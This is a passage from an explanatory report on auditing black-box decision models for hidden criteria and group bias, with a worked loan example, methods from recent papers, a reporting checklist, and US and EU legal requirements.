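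If only a few dividends are nonzero, an auditor can search for them by using each answer to choose the next query. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output with all features present, which is the sum of all dividends, and splits the dividends into a group that involves some chosen features and a group that does not. For the refused loan applicant, removing the postcode raises the score from 55 to 70, so the dividends of all sets containing the postcode add up to −15. The algorithm keeps splitting each group with a nonzero total until it contains only one set, and drops any group whose total is zero.

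If s dividends are nonzero and each involves at most d of the n features, the search takes on the order of s × d × log(n/d) queries. For 100 nonzero dividends, each involving up to five of 315 features, that is about 3,000 queries, times a constant the formula omits. Unlike the same group's earlier dividend algorithm, this one does not assume that interactions are randomly located.

An adaptive search can miss nonzero dividends because it abandons any branch whose dividends add up to zero. Erginbas and colleagues assume that dividends never cancel in this way, which is reasonable for random numbers but not for a lender's rules. For example, the lender might subtract 30 points for the flag, the form or both. For an applicant with both, removing the flag changes nothing, because the form still triggers the penalty. The flag's own −30 and the pair's +30 add up to zero, so the search drops them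 and reports only the form. A single query about someone with the flag and the standard form would expose the mistake. An auditor should therefore set aside some queries to check the search's predictions on other coalitions.

Software testers face a related problem because some bugs appear only when a program runs with a particular combination of options. *Efficient Heuristics and Exact Methods for Pairwise Interaction Sampling* (2025) is about finding the smallest set of configurations in which every possible pair of settings occurs at least once. In the loan model, four applicants are enough: (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), who score 50, 35, 70 and 85. But a lender with the formula 50 + 35I − 15L, which has no joint effect and ignores the postcode, would give all four the same scores. An auditor has to compare several outputs to recognise a hidden criterion, unlike a tester, who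 can recognise a crash when it happens. Covering every pair therefore helps an auditor choose varied applicants, but it does not replace the paired queries.

### Active auditing of population groups

Most recent work on adaptive querying estimates a gap between population groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better a model ranks cases from one group than from another. After each batch of answers, the method trains two small language models that agree closely with the answers so far, one to make the gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The next batch consists of the texts on which the two models differ most, and the audit ends when their gaps are close.

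For a hate speech classifier with a planted bias, this method took 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02, while sampling that balanced the groups took 5,956. For a commercial model that matched biographies to professions, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The advantage depends on the precision required. At an error of 0.05, this method took 148 queries on the biographies and balanced sampling took 212, while a simplified version of the method took only 100.

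*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an audit in which the auditor gets less information. Each query contains one person from each population group, and the model's owner returns only the differences between their outcomes, which protects the model from being copied. The auditor can still plot the average difference against a feature such as income to see where the groups diverge most.

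For the loan model, such a plot would highlight the flagged postcodes, where the loan decision depends only on the form. But a lender who looks only at income could produce the same plot if, in those postcodes, every applicant who used the standard form had a high income and no other applicant did. Ajarra and Basu therefore warn against reading their results as feature importance. An auditor can use the plot to choose which applicants to query, then change their postcode and form directly.

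Their method has a version for owners who falsify some answers. It sends several similar queries and takes the most common response. On data about reoffending, when each answer had a 40 percent chance of being falsified, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The error of a method that first reconstructs the model rose from 0 to 0.074. However, taking the most common response relies on similar people usually getting the same result, so it could also hide a real rule that affects only a few of them.

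Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not always help. If the owner could have built models that differ on any single query but agree on all the rest, the auditor cannot use earlier answers to choose the next query. Ajarra and Basu prove that the bound on the number of queries is then the same as for randomly chosen queries. A hidden criterion that affects very few applicants comes close to this case.

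### What the report may claim

Three model outputs are enough to show that the combination of postcode flag and form changed the decision about the refused applicant. The score of the actual application led to refusal, while the score with only the flag removed and the score with only the form changed to the standard one would each have led to approval. Anyone with access to the same version of the model can repeat these queries.

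A statement about all applicants needs more evidence. The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so the auditor can test each one and state the complete rule. Most models have far too many possible inputs for that, and the number of queries needed to guarantee finding an effect grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together. An ordinary audit therefore cannot support the claim that no hidden criterion exists.

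The auditor can make a limited claim instead. If switching the postcode flag changes none of the decisions for 300 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that this switch would change the decision for fewer than 1 percent of applicants. For a lender with 50,000 applicants, up to 500 people could still be affected, and the result covers no other change.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for making the attribution scores reproducible. This is how an auditor might complete it for the refused applicant.

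| Item | Entry for the loan audit |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Version and date of the queries; score in points for one applicant |
| Features | Income, postcode flag and form, each 0 or 1; signed scores |
| Reference data | (0,0,0), repeated with (0,0,1) |
| Value function | Single reference case replaces absent features |
| Coalitions | All eight |
| Axioms | Shapley values add up to the total difference, but can be zero for a feature that changed the decision |
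| Approximation | None; repeated queries gave identical scores |
| Sanity check | Deleting the penalty from the formula changes the pair's dividend from −30 to 0 |
| Faithfulness and stability | Dividends reproduce all eight outputs, single scores only four; single scores change with the reference case |
| Known failures | Opposite effects of the postcode cancel in its Shapley value |

The sanity check tests whether the scores change when someone alters the model or its training data. An outside auditor usually cannot alter either and should write that nobody ran the check.

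Sarpong and Commey propose the list for attribution studies in general, and it is not an established standard. An audit report also needs the statement and limit that the auditor wrote down beforehand, and the raw inputs and outputs of every direct query, including those that found nothing. It should list what the auditor did not test, such as features that stayed fixed, values that never occurred in a query, combinations of three or more features, and later versions of the model. If the untested items include an input that was part of the original suspicion, the audit is unfinished.

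### What the law asks for

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant specific reasons or explain the right to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, requires the statement to give the principal reasons, and a failing score is not a sufficient reason. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored and must not leave out a principal one. It does not prescribe a method for selecting them. One of its examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and another with all applicants, so the choice of reference data arises here too.

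A notice that listed only the factors with negative Shapley values for the refused applicant would mention the form and omit the postcode, even though removing the postcode flag would have led to approval. The direct queries identify both factors. The commentary's examples compare the points for each factor separately and do not cover a penalty that two factors trigger together.

These requirements appear to be unchanged in late 2026, although related rules and guidance have changed. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices, one about complex algorithms, that the bureau withdrew in May 2025. In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation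 B*. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to refusal notices.

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article prescribes Shapley values or any other attribution method. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for these systems. Those sections include Article 13, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so an auditor should check the amended act to see whether it was postponed too.
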